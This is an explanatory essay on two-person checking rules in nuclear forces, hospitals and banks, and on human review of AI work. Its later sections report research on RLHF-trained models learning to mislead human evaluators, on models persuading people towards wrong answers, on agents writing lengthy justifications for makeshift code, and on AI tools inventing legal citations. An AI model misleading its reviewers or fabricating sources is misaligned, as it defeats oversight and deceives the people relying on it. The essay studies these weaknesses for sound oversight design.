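The Air Force investigated for six weeks and relieved several officers of command, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force releases B-52 munitions transfer investigation results*. DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* lists the failures that Major General Richard Newton described when he presented the findings:

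- Crews in the weapons storage area did not inspect all of the pylons.
- The crew that towed the pylon to the aircraft did not inspect the missiles.
- Minot's control centre did not look up the pylon's status in its database.
- The bomber's navigator checked the missiles on the right wing but not those on the left.

A separate task force of the Defense Science Board (2007), led by retired general Larry Welch, looked for systemic causes and made 16 recommendations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* quotes the task force's finding that the required procedures "were not followed".

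After landing, the missiles sat unnoticed at Barksdale for another nine hours. According to the magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*, an airman preparing to unload the left pylon then saw something wrong and called a supervisor. Someone shone a flashlight through a small window in one of the missiles and saw a live warhead. PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007) cites an Associated Press report that 36 hours had passed before the Air Force accounted for the weapons.

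Four independent checks should almost never fail together. If each group skipped its check on one flight in ten, for unrelated reasons, all four checks would be missed on one flight in 10,000. If each group skipped half of its checks, that would rise to one flight in 16. Either the Air Force was extremely unlucky, or skipping checks had become common, or the failures were connected. For example, later groups may have assumed an earlier one had already checked.

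The two-person rule probably could not have prevented this. The rule applies to nuclear weapons, and once the staff believed that the warheads were dummies, they had no reason to apply it to the missiles. A larger towing crew would have helped only if someone in it had looked through the window.

Workers may skip checks out of dedication as well as laziness. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, argues that the most dedicated workers will get around a safety measure if it stops them from finishing a job. For example, they prop open a locked door because they have a deadline to meet and the danger is unlikely. Norman doubts that training alone can solve this.

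### When both people are the problem

The rule depends on at least one of the two people being honest, free to act and awake. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that officials had added guards at her home after death threats, mainly to protect her from an attack from outside. One killer was a guard she had known for years, and the other was new. The guide also cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

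Criminals can also force two honest people to cooperate. The vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004, robbers took members of both managers' families hostage, and the managers then helped them steal £26.5 million. A court later acquitted one of the managers of being a willing accomplice.

The known cases in the nuclear forces are less dramatic. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that some time after the Minot flight, missile crew members fell asleep while they were supposed to be guarding a container of missile codes. The Air Force said that the codes had stayed locked up and were out of date, so other safeguards had worked, but being together had not kept the crew members awake. The defence trade site IDGA described an internal email about the 91st Missile Wing, where some officers seemed unwilling to report colleagues who broke the rules.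 The system relies on each person to report the other, so this reluctance is a serious weakness.

These cases do not show how often the rule works. As Pedersen points out, nobody can count the acts that two-person control has prevented, because they never happened. If no one had ever tried to misuse a weapon, the record would look the same as if the rule had stopped a hundred attempts. Air Force units must report violations, and those reports could show how often people break the rule, but not how many of them meant harm.

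### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could backfire in three ways.

The first is common-mode failure, in which one fault disables everything. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of an aircraft with several engines. Each extra engine can keep the plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them all. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing, a figure chosen here for illustration, a plane with one engine crashes 10% of the time, a plane with two crashes 8.2% of the time, and a plane with three crashes 11.5%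 of the time. A guard who secretly works for terrorists is like the engine that catches fire, and a larger guard force is more likely to include one.

The second is shirking, Sagan's name for social loafing among guards. He illustrated it with a model in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points.

The third is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a backup exists. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a cold night. Each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber seals to contain hot gas, one a backup for the other. Four managers at the company that made the boosters had wanted to postpone the launch, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold had weakened both seals. Others blame pressure to launch on time, or an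 engineering culture that had gradually come to accept the risk, and these explanations could all be partly true.

Organisations that use AI could overcompensate too. If a stadium's managers know that two guards will check every face match, they might lower the face recognition system's threshold or buy a cheaper system. The guards would then have more false matches to reject, and could confirm more of them than one guard did before the change.

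### Replies to Sagan

Bunn, who later wrote the guide to insider threats with Sagan, replied to him in the same journal. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) accepted that guards affect each other's performance, but showed that Sagan's shirking result depends heavily on his assumptions. For each extra guard, Sagan subtracted 15 points from everyone's effectiveness, while Bunn multiplied it by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job, calculated from each set of assumptions.

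| Number of guards | Sagan, minus 15 points each time | Bunn, multiplied by 0.85 | Bunn, multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the multiplying versions were more plausible. Many sites have large guard forces, so the people who run them evidently don't think six guards are useless.

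The second row matters most for a two-person rule. The second guard helps in every version, including Sagan's, where the chance of failure falls from 25% to 16%. Without any shirking it would fall to about 6%, so shirking removes about half of the benefit. The second guard would stop helping only if each guard's effectiveness dropped from 75% to 50%. Sagan's numbers therefore give more reason to avoid adding a third or fourth guard than a second.

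Bunn also gave reasons why adding guards might make each guard more effective. Guards at some power plants had said that they would probably run away from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule to its own critical tasks, which limits what a single traitor can do. But Bunn added dangers that Sagan had not mentioned. If a site increases guard coverage by making the same people work longer hours, they get tired, and if it hires in a hurry, it may check backgrounds less carefully. An organisation that starts requiring two confirmations for every AI output without hiring anyone could tire its checkers in the same way.

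But Bunn had no more evidence than Sagan about the size of these effects. He wrote that there were no public data on them and proposed collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. Even these exercises might not reveal shirking, because the guards know when one is taking place.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation and found support for two of them. In the model, managers keep hiring guards until security reaches the level they want. With common-mode failure, security rose at first and then fell, because a larger force was harder to supervise and more infiltrators got in. Shirking made the system inefficient and worsened the damage from infiltrators, but did not make the system backfire. Overcompensation left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators without making security collapse.

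The result on shirking depends on how far a guard's effectiveness is assumed to fall as colleagues are added. In Ghaffarzadegan's earlier conference version of the model, it never falls below 55% of normal, whereas in Sagan's it can fall to zero. Ghaffarzadegan chose these numbers without data on real guards, so the simulation shows what follows from each assumption but not which one is right. Its most useful result may be that security reached the intended level when managers improved their ability to supervise guards as they hired more of them.

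Ghaffarzadegan also notes George Apostolakis's objection that extra guards may not be redundant in the engineering sense, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job. One guard usually cannot fight off a group of attackers, so a defence may need two. In dual confirmation, each person can compare two faces without help, so the second is a backup. Sagan's worry about shirking may therefore apply better to people who check AI outputs than to the guards he was writing about.

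### What carries over to AI

The nuclear rule suits AI systems that can take irreversible actions, such as deleting a company's records or sending a large payment. If the software carries out such an action only after two people have approved it, neither the AI nor one careless or malicious employee can trigger it alone. The equipment should enforce the rule, as it does in a missile silo. Each person needs credentials that the other cannot use, and enough knowledge of the task to recognise a wrong action.

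A system can also require the second person to repeat the work instead of just approving it, which is close to a blind check. Pedersen describes ISE-T, an experimental tool that has two administrators separately make the same change on copies of a computer system. It accepts the change only if the results match. In a test, the researchers asked people to plant a hidden way into the system. Each person did it differently, so ISE-T detected every attempt. It would not stop two administrators who agreed in advance to make the same harmful change, and it would be too slow for routine work.

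Verifying an AI's answer is harder because there is usually nothing like a launch code to compare it with. At the stadium, a two-person rule can stop a guard with a grudge from banning a man on his own authority, if the second guard looks at the pictures. But if the man only resembles the one who threw the punch, two honest guards may both confirm the match. Separate passwords and a strict log would not prevent that mistake, but the second guard might catch it by checking whether the man's season ticket was used that day.

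## How often do double checks in hospitals and banks become rubber-stamping?

Researchers who watched nurses give medicines in a Sydney children's hospital found that the nurses did 93.5% of the required double checks, but only 1% of the doses got a blind check. Error rates were about the same with and without the second nurse. In simulations where nurses check separately, pairs catch more planted errors than one nurse does. No public figures show how often second approvals in banks are rubber stamps, but two Citibank mistakes, of about $900 million and $81 trillion, got past everyone who had to approve them.

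A second person can fail to catch an error in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. They may skip the check, or skip the step that contains the error. They may do a primed check, looking only for signs that the first answer is right. Or both people may hold the same false belief, so each can examine the work carefully and still approve it.

### What nurses did on children's wards

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues against mandatory double checks, drawing largely on research by a team at Macquarie University in Sydney. In a study published in 2021, the team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

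The hospital required a blind check for most medicines. The second nurse had to verify the prescription, the calculation and the amount in the syringe, and the nurses were not supposed to share any details beforehand. The policy included a flow chart showing who should do what.

| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses watched | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses double-checked | 3,332 (93.5%) | 416 (26.4%) |
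| Blind double checks | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without a full double check | 71 | 37 |

The error rates are high partly because the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for doses given early or late.

Some primed checks may have been mostly independent, because the team classed a check as primed if one nurse gave the other a detail at any step. A nurse who hears the name of a drug can also still read the label. So we can't conclude that 99% of the required checks were rubber stamps. But if primed checks had been stopping many errors, the doses that got them should have had fewer errors than the doses that didn't.

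The study could have missed a modest benefit, because only 231 of the required checks were missing or incomplete, which left few doses for comparison. After the team adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a required double check, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study also included only 43 blind checks, too few to show whether blind checks work.

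Nearly all of the optional checks were primed too, yet they were associated with fewer errors. One possible explanation is that nurses asked for a second opinion when they were unsure, so the colleague had a real question to answer. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. Another possible explanation is that nurses who had time to find a colleague were less rushed and would have made fewer errors anyway. The team adjusted for several such differences, but only a randomised trial could rule them out as the cause.

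If the first explanation is right, a guard who asks a colleague about one doubtful face may get a more careful answer than a guard who needs a second signature on every match.

### Two signatures without two checks

Hospitals often ask for independent double checks without explaining what independence means. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. All of them required double checks for at least some drugs, and 63% required the checks to be independent. Only 26% explained how to make checks independent or why it matters.

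Halligan and colleagues also surveyed 48 of the trusts' medication safety officers. Only 4% said that staff always followed the policy, and a third said they followed it some of the time. One officer thought that the first nurse often asks "can you check this morphine?" but should ask "what is this?" To answer the second question, the colleague has to read the label. A guard could likewise ask "which of these people is he?" instead of "this is him, isn't it?"

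Some nurses skip double-checking the dose calculation, the step that most needs a second person. A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues describes a British children's hospital where observers watched 2,000 doses. Nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Repeating a calculation takes more thought than comparing two labels, and two signatures on the chart would not show whether anyone had repeated it.

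*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* gives a rough idea of how often double checks fail because steps are skipped. Researchers watched staff treat a simulated child in an emergency and found 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the faulty step but did not recognise the mistake. In the other 15, they had presumably skipped that step. Requiring a complete check might have helped with those 15, but it would not have helped with the 14, where the nurses may have primed each other or shared a misunderstanding.

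Nurses sometimes cut a check short because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse or a belief that the check isn't needed, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review. Software can also discourage checks. In the Sydney study, both nurses had to log on to the electronic medicines system to sign for a check, and the odds of their doing a required double check were 28% lower with this system than with paper charts. A provider that implements Article 14(5) by making two guards log in should make the second login quick, or guards may look for ways around it.

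### What happens when nurses check separately

In simulations, researchers can plant errors and count how many nurses catch. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass et al., 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to two scenarios. The patient needed insulin in one scenario, which required a double check, and the sedative midazolam in the other, which only one nurse had to check. Each scenario contained a wrong dose and a wrong drug.

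Double-checking caught both errors more often than single-checking, but most pairs of nurses still missed the wrong dose. According to Koyama, 33% of the double-check group caught it, compared with 9% of the single-check group. For the wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%.

These differences look too large for a second nurse alone to explain. If one nurse catches 9% of wrong doses, two independent nurses should catch about 17%, and if one catches 54% of wrong drugs, two should catch about 79%. The pairs caught more than this in both cases. With only about 20 pairs in each group, this could be chance, and the difference for the wrong dose was not statistically significant. Nurses may also be more careful with insulin than with midazolam regardless of the rules, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the double check.

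The pairs caught both errors more often when they checked blind than when one nurse primed the other. Rank can also have a priming effect. Koyama reports that some junior nurses in this simulation did not correct a more senior nurse's error.

A later trial by Westbrook's team, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), avoids the problem of the two drugs because the same nurses worked under both conditions. In 41 simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with planted errors, using single checks and blind double checks in a randomised order.

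| Nurses | Errors caught, one nurse | Errors caught, blind double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years' experience or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

If two nurses each catch 66.3% of errors and their misses are independent, together they should catch 88.6%. The actual pairs caught 77.7%, so the second nurse added about half the benefit that an independent check would have. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of 0.49 between their misses, close to the high level in the nuclear engineers' table, even though these nurses were checking blind.

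Social loafing caused some of the shortfall. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they worked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They knew that a colleague would check after them, and a blind check doesn't hide that. Students in the Berlin experiments loafed less when they expected feedback on their own checks, and expecting feedback might help nurses too.

Less experienced nurses caught fewer errors in pairs than alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that experienced nurses caught more errors in pairs. Nobody knows why they did worse alone. They may have relied on habit, which a second check would interrupt.

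### Why the wards and the simulations differ

Double checks can work well in simulation but poorly on the wards if nurses rarely do them blind. In the simulation trial, nurses did blind checks because the researchers required them. On the Sydney wards, under the policy, nurses did them for 1% of doses. If a blind check prevented half of all errors and a primed check prevented none, the policy would reduce errors by only 0.5%, from 72 per 100 doses to about 71.6, a change too small for a study of 5,000 doses to detect.

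In experiments, researchers plant a wrong drug or dose where a second nurse can find it, but on a ward some errors happen after the check, such as when a nurse sets the speed of an infusion pump. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, only 3% of the departures from correct procedure happened while staff were giving the drug, but these made up a third of those that contributed most to clinically significant errors. A safety officer told Halligan and colleagues that checks on the wards may cover the preparation but not the pump. Similarly, even if two guards correctly confirm a face match, the club can still ban the wrong man if someone then types in another supporter's membership number.

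Nurses in a simulation may also check more carefully because they suspect planted errors. The Sydney nurses knew an observer was following them, but on an ordinary shift they had less reason to expect a mistake in any particular syringe.

The second nurse's instructions also matter. In a simulation cited in ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, nurses caught 80% of errors in which a drug was for a different patient when their checklist included a prompt to verify the patient's identity, but only 15% when it did not. Two guards might therefore do better with a form that lists the ears, jaw and hairline for comparison than with one that says "confirm match", though passport officers trained to compare features did no better than the public.

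### Whether hospitals should keep the rule

Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of double-checking medicines, but rated only three as good quality. One of these, from Finland, found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. Another was the simulation by Douglass and colleagues. The third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double checks reduce errors or harm.

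The randomised trials on real wards did not settle whether double-checking reduces errors. In a 1992 trial on Australian geriatric wards, there were 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one. But the researchers relied partly on staff to report their own errors, so they probably missed many. In a later trial of insulin injections, researchers counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-check group and from medical records in the other group, which probably made double-checking look better than it was.

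The Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that good studies are scarce, but argues that hospitals should keep using blind double checks judiciously. This is fair, because weak evidence of a benefit doesn't show that the checks have none.

Westbrook would go further and let nurses decide when they need a second check. In the Sydney study, each required check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which the team estimated would total 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital. Patients may also wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics while a nurse looks for a colleague. Westbrook cites a 2024 study in which Leah Konwinski and colleagues examined an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and length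 of stay did not increase in the study, which covered 40 months and 4,417 children. But fatal drug errors are rare, so even a study of that size might miss a small increase in deaths.

The case against the rule is strong for primed checks and weaker for blind ones. In the simulation trial, pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses did. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when they worked in pairs, but this describes each nurse's own performance. A better argument against blind checks is that nurses overwhelmingly said they could not do them on a busy ward, and the 1% figure suggests they were right.

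British researchers began a five-year programme in January 2025 to develop a safe way for one nurse, instead of two, to check medicines. They plan to test it in a trial that introduces the change to different groups at different times (Halligan, 2025).

### Makers and checkers in banks

Banks call their version of the two-person rule "maker-checker". One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and the software holds it until a second employee, the checker, approves it from a separate login. Some large payments also need approval from a third employee. The procedure makes it harder for one employee to steal and is also supposed to catch typing mistakes.

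The check is usually primed, because the checker opens a form that the maker has already filled in. The bank could make it blind by having the checker enter the amount from the customer's original instruction, and blocking the payment if the two entries differ. This would take longer, but it would catch an extra zero unless both people made the same mistake.

### Three people and one misunderstanding

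In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders only interest, but it also sent them about $900 million of its own money as repayment of the principal, which was not yet due.

The trial court's decision of February 2021 explains how this happened. The easiest way to pay the interest in the bank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal account. To divert it, staff had to fill in three fields, as the bank's instructions stated. The maker filled in only one, believing that was enough, and the checker and a senior approver both agreed.

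The software warned that money was about to leave the bank. But the three expected to send out the interest, so the warning matched what they believed. They discovered the mistake the next day.

This failure came from a shared mistaken belief rather than from rubber-stamping. The approver could have studied the form carefully and still approved it, because it looked exactly as all three people thought it should. A blind check would not have helped either, because each of them would probably have filled in the same single field when working alone. In the joint-miss formula, their correlation on this error was close to 1, and a fourth approver with the same belief would not have caught it. To catch the error, someone needed to consult the instructions or see a preview of the total amount that would leave the bank.

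Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the trial court let them keep it. *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that an appeal court overturned that decision. The lenders could see how much money had arrived, though not how the form had been filled in. The debt was not yet due, and the judges thought the payment was unusual enough for the lenders to have suspected a mistake.

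The same weakness could affect AI systems that act through unfamiliar software. Suppose an AI agent proposes a command to archive a company's old records, and two administrators approve it because both think "archive" keeps a copy. If the command actually deletes the records, they will be lost even though both administrators were honest and careful. A trial run on a few records might reveal the mistake in time to save the rest.

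### The $81 trillion credit

The same bank made a much larger mistake in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) reports that a sanctions filter had blocked four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in the system, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

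A second official checked the transaction and missed the error too. It went through the next morning, and 90 minutes later a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit within hours, and no money left the bank. It told CBS News that a payment of this size could not have been executed (*Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*).

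Unlike the Revlon mistake, this one took no special knowledge of the software to spot. Anyone who compared the amount with the $280 on the original payments should have seen it. The second official may have approved the entry without reading the amount, which would be rubber-stamping, or may have read it on a screen that made the extra digits hard to notice. Gandel and Franklin do not say what the official looked at.

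The third employee caught the error by looking at different information. An extra row of zeros may be easy to overlook on a cluttered form, but it produces an absurd account balance. This fits Littlewood and Miller's argument for checkers who use different methods. The late check was enough only because the bank could reverse the credit. A check that comes 90 minutes late would not protect a patient who has already had the injection.

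The two cases do not show how often checkers in banks fail. Gandel and Franklin report that Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023, but they do not say how many errors its checkers stopped. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no complete public count.

Software can catch some errors without a second person. A fixed limit on payment size would block an $81 trillion payment every time, whereas a human checker might miss it because they are tired or trust a colleague. The limit would be less useful against a mistake like the Revlon payment, because a large bank also sends genuine payments of that size.

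## Can two people check AI work that is long, persuasive or beyond their expertise?

Two people are probably much worse at catching errors in long, persuasive or highly technical AI work than in a face match. Carefully reading one large code change from 2026 would take them about 10,000 hours in total. A convincing explanation can persuade both of them, and if neither knows the subject, both may trust the AI. Tests, AI reviewers and proof-checking software can do some of the checking, but people still have to check that the software is testing or proving the right thing.

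Scalable oversight is the research field that deals with this problem. An early paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), gave the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away rubbish but keep anything that might belong to someone. People don't want to be asked about every item, so the robot has to behave well with only occasional checks.

Faces and scans are easier to check than a long computer program. A guard compares two pictures and answers yes or no, and a radiologist reads a mammogram in under a minute. Many missed cancers come to light within a few years, so screening programmes can find out how well their readers did. A long program contains thousands of decisions, and a mistake in one may stay hidden until an unusual input triggers it.

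Gaube, Langer and colleagues write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that catching an AI's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseers can identify them and do anything about them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues similarly require "epistemic access", meaning that the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose the right response. A dual confirmation rule gives both people the power to stop an output, but not the time or knowledge to recognise when they should.

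### Reading a million lines of code

Bun is a program that developers use to run JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents running a pre-release Claude model translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the original had 535,496 lines, and the finished change added 1,009,272. The agents took 11 days.

The time two people need to review that change depends on how fast they can read without missing too much. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that developers who reviewed code at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review*, a guide from a company that sells review software, reports that people find significantly fewer defects when they read more than 500 lines an hour. It also advises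 against reviewing for more than an hour at a time, so the last column of the table assumes four hours of reading a day and 250 working days a year.

| Reading speed | One reader | Two readers, total | Time until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 5,046 hours | 10,093 hours | 5 years |
| 500 lines an hour | 2,019 hours | 4,037 hours | 2 years |

The project would have needed about 230 reviewers, reading at the slower speed, for two people to read every line within the 11 days that the agents took. Reading the Zig original as well, to compare the two versions, would add 5,355 hours. Reviewers who already knew the original might go faster, because the translation follows it closely. But the developers Kemerer and Paulk studied were reviewing small programs they had written themselves, which should be easier than reviewing someone else's.

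Even after all this reading, two reviewers would still miss many defects. If each catches 55% of them and their misses are independent, about 20% get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the joint-miss formula gives about 33%.

Sumner relied mainly on other checks. Two more Claude agents reviewed every line and were told to look for reasons the code was wrong. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, had to pass on every type of computer Bun supports. Sumner watched whether the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, confirmed that the tests were running and not skipped, and read "a lot of the code" himself. One person therefore supervised the checking and sampled its results, which is much less work than confirming every line.

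The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the instruction to update a list sat inside an "assert" statement, which tests that something is true. Zig always ran the instruction. Rust removes the kind of assert the agents chose, and everything inside it, from the finished product, so the list stopped updating. Two human reviewers comparing the code side by side could easily have missed this too, because the two lines look almost the same.

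Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines, and the new version also fixed 128 old bugs. But the nineteen are only the faults people had found by July, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Nobody compared the new version with one that people had reviewed in the ordinary way.

### What companies ask of reviewers

Amazon became the best-known example of a company asking for more human review after a series of outages in its online shop in March 2026. According to The Decoder, which summarised a Financial Times report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for any change they made with AI. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement.

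NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, described a different rule. For 90 days, engineers had to get two people to review their work before changing any of about 335 critical systems. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts can be true if the two-reviewer rule covered all changes to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

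Two reviewers might not have prevented the outages. According to the documents, someone released the change that caused one of them, in which Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, without going through the formal approval process. A second reviewer wouldn't have seen that change either. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that the engineer had followed bad advice an AI agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. Two reviewers who trusted the same wiki would probably have approved the change, much as three Citibank employees approved the Revlon payment because they all misunderstood the form.

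Senior engineers know more than junior ones, but there are fewer of them. Suppose one senior engineer approves the work of five juniors who each submit 500 lines of code a day. Reading it all at 200 lines an hour would take twelve and a half hours. The senior engineer would have to skim, and the juniors might check their own work less carefully because they expect the senior to find any mistakes.

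By contrast, the Anthropic team behind the coding agent Claude Code wants most code changes to involve at most one human, who may be the person who submitted the change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes most of the changes. Automated tests and AI reviewers examine each one, and a classifier then decides whether it needs approval from no people, one or two. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

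The number of changes explains the choice. Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from the Claude Code team's, went from about 2,500 changes a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. If two people each spent ten minutes on every one of 30,000 changes, reviewing would take 10,000 hours a day, or eight hours each for 1,250 people.

Wang reports that between June and September the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of changes it accepted, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but if the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone 20% more changes in total. Better AI models could also explain the improvement. The share also leaves out bad changes that nobody has noticed, such as one with a hidden security hole.

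Most companies still ask people to review AI-written code, but those people often don't fully understand it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 82% of whom said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before accepting it. Yet 58% said reviewers understood the code's purpose but not every detail, and another 11% said reviewers mostly checked whether it ran and passed its tests. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in showing that human reviewers can't keep up.

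The same survey asked who is responsible when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system accepts it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change, and only 14% named the person who approved it. If approvers don't expect to be blamed for a bad change, they have less reason to read it closely, and a second approver has even less.

### Answers that persuade both reviewers

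AI systems can learn to make their mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people judge a model's answers and the training rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. If an evaluator mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, the training rewards it as if it were right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in ordinary training, when nobody is trying to make the model deceptive. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about long passages or solved programming problems. The training made the model more convincing but no better at either task. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programming problems.

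If those figures are percentage points, a hypothetical evaluator who approved 40% of the wrong reading answers before the training would approve about 64% after it. Two independent evaluators would both approve 16% of the wrong answers before the training and about 41% after it. The second person would still help, but two people after the training would catch no more wrong answers than one person did before it.

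The two evaluators probably wouldn't be independent either, because both would read the same argument. A blind check prevents one evaluator from persuading the other, but the AI's argument can still persuade both. For example, if a wrong answer cites a plausible passage and leaves out the sentence that contradicts it, anyone who reads only the answer will miss that sentence. With a correlation of 0.5 between the evaluators' errors, the pair would approve 53% of the wrong answers.

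The time limit probably made the evaluators worse than they would have been with an hour for each answer. But reviewers at work also have limited time, and the models in the experiment were far less capable than those of late 2026.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had people take a quiz while chatting with either a language model or a person who earned money for changing their answers. The model was better than the human persuaders at moving people towards both right and wrong answers. Unlike the model that Wen and colleagues trained, this one was told to argue for a particular answer, so the experiment shows how far a model can mislead people when told to argue for a wrong answer, not how often models mislead people by accident.

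A possible remedy is for one reviewer to start from the AI's explanation and the other to look up the facts without seeing it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives some support for this. People checked factual claims faster with an AI's explanation than with search results, and about as accurately overall, but they relied on the explanations too much when these were wrong. Reading explanations both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance but did not work significantly better than search results.

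The Bun project similarly showed its AI reviewers the code but none of the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. Sumner also noticed that the agents were writing suspiciously long comments to justify makeshift solutions. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. That rule would also reject some good code, but it stops longer excuses from improving the chance of approval.

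Another remedy is to let the reviewer hear the opposing case. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked judges to answer questions about stories they could not read in full. When one expert who had read the story argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, the judges were right 74% of the time. When two experts argued for opposite answers, the judges were right 84% of the time. The experts were human, but the result suggests that an organisation might gain more from asking its second person to argue against the AI than from asking for a second verdict on the AI's case.

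### Court filings that several lawyers let through

Lawyers have repeatedly filed documents citing cases that an AI invented, even when more than one lawyer was responsible for the document. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca had not read the cases it cited, and at least six did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

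Three lawyers signed a filing in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming case, but that did not keep out invented citations. One of them had used his firm's AI tool to add citations, and eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each, because signing a court document means vouching for it.

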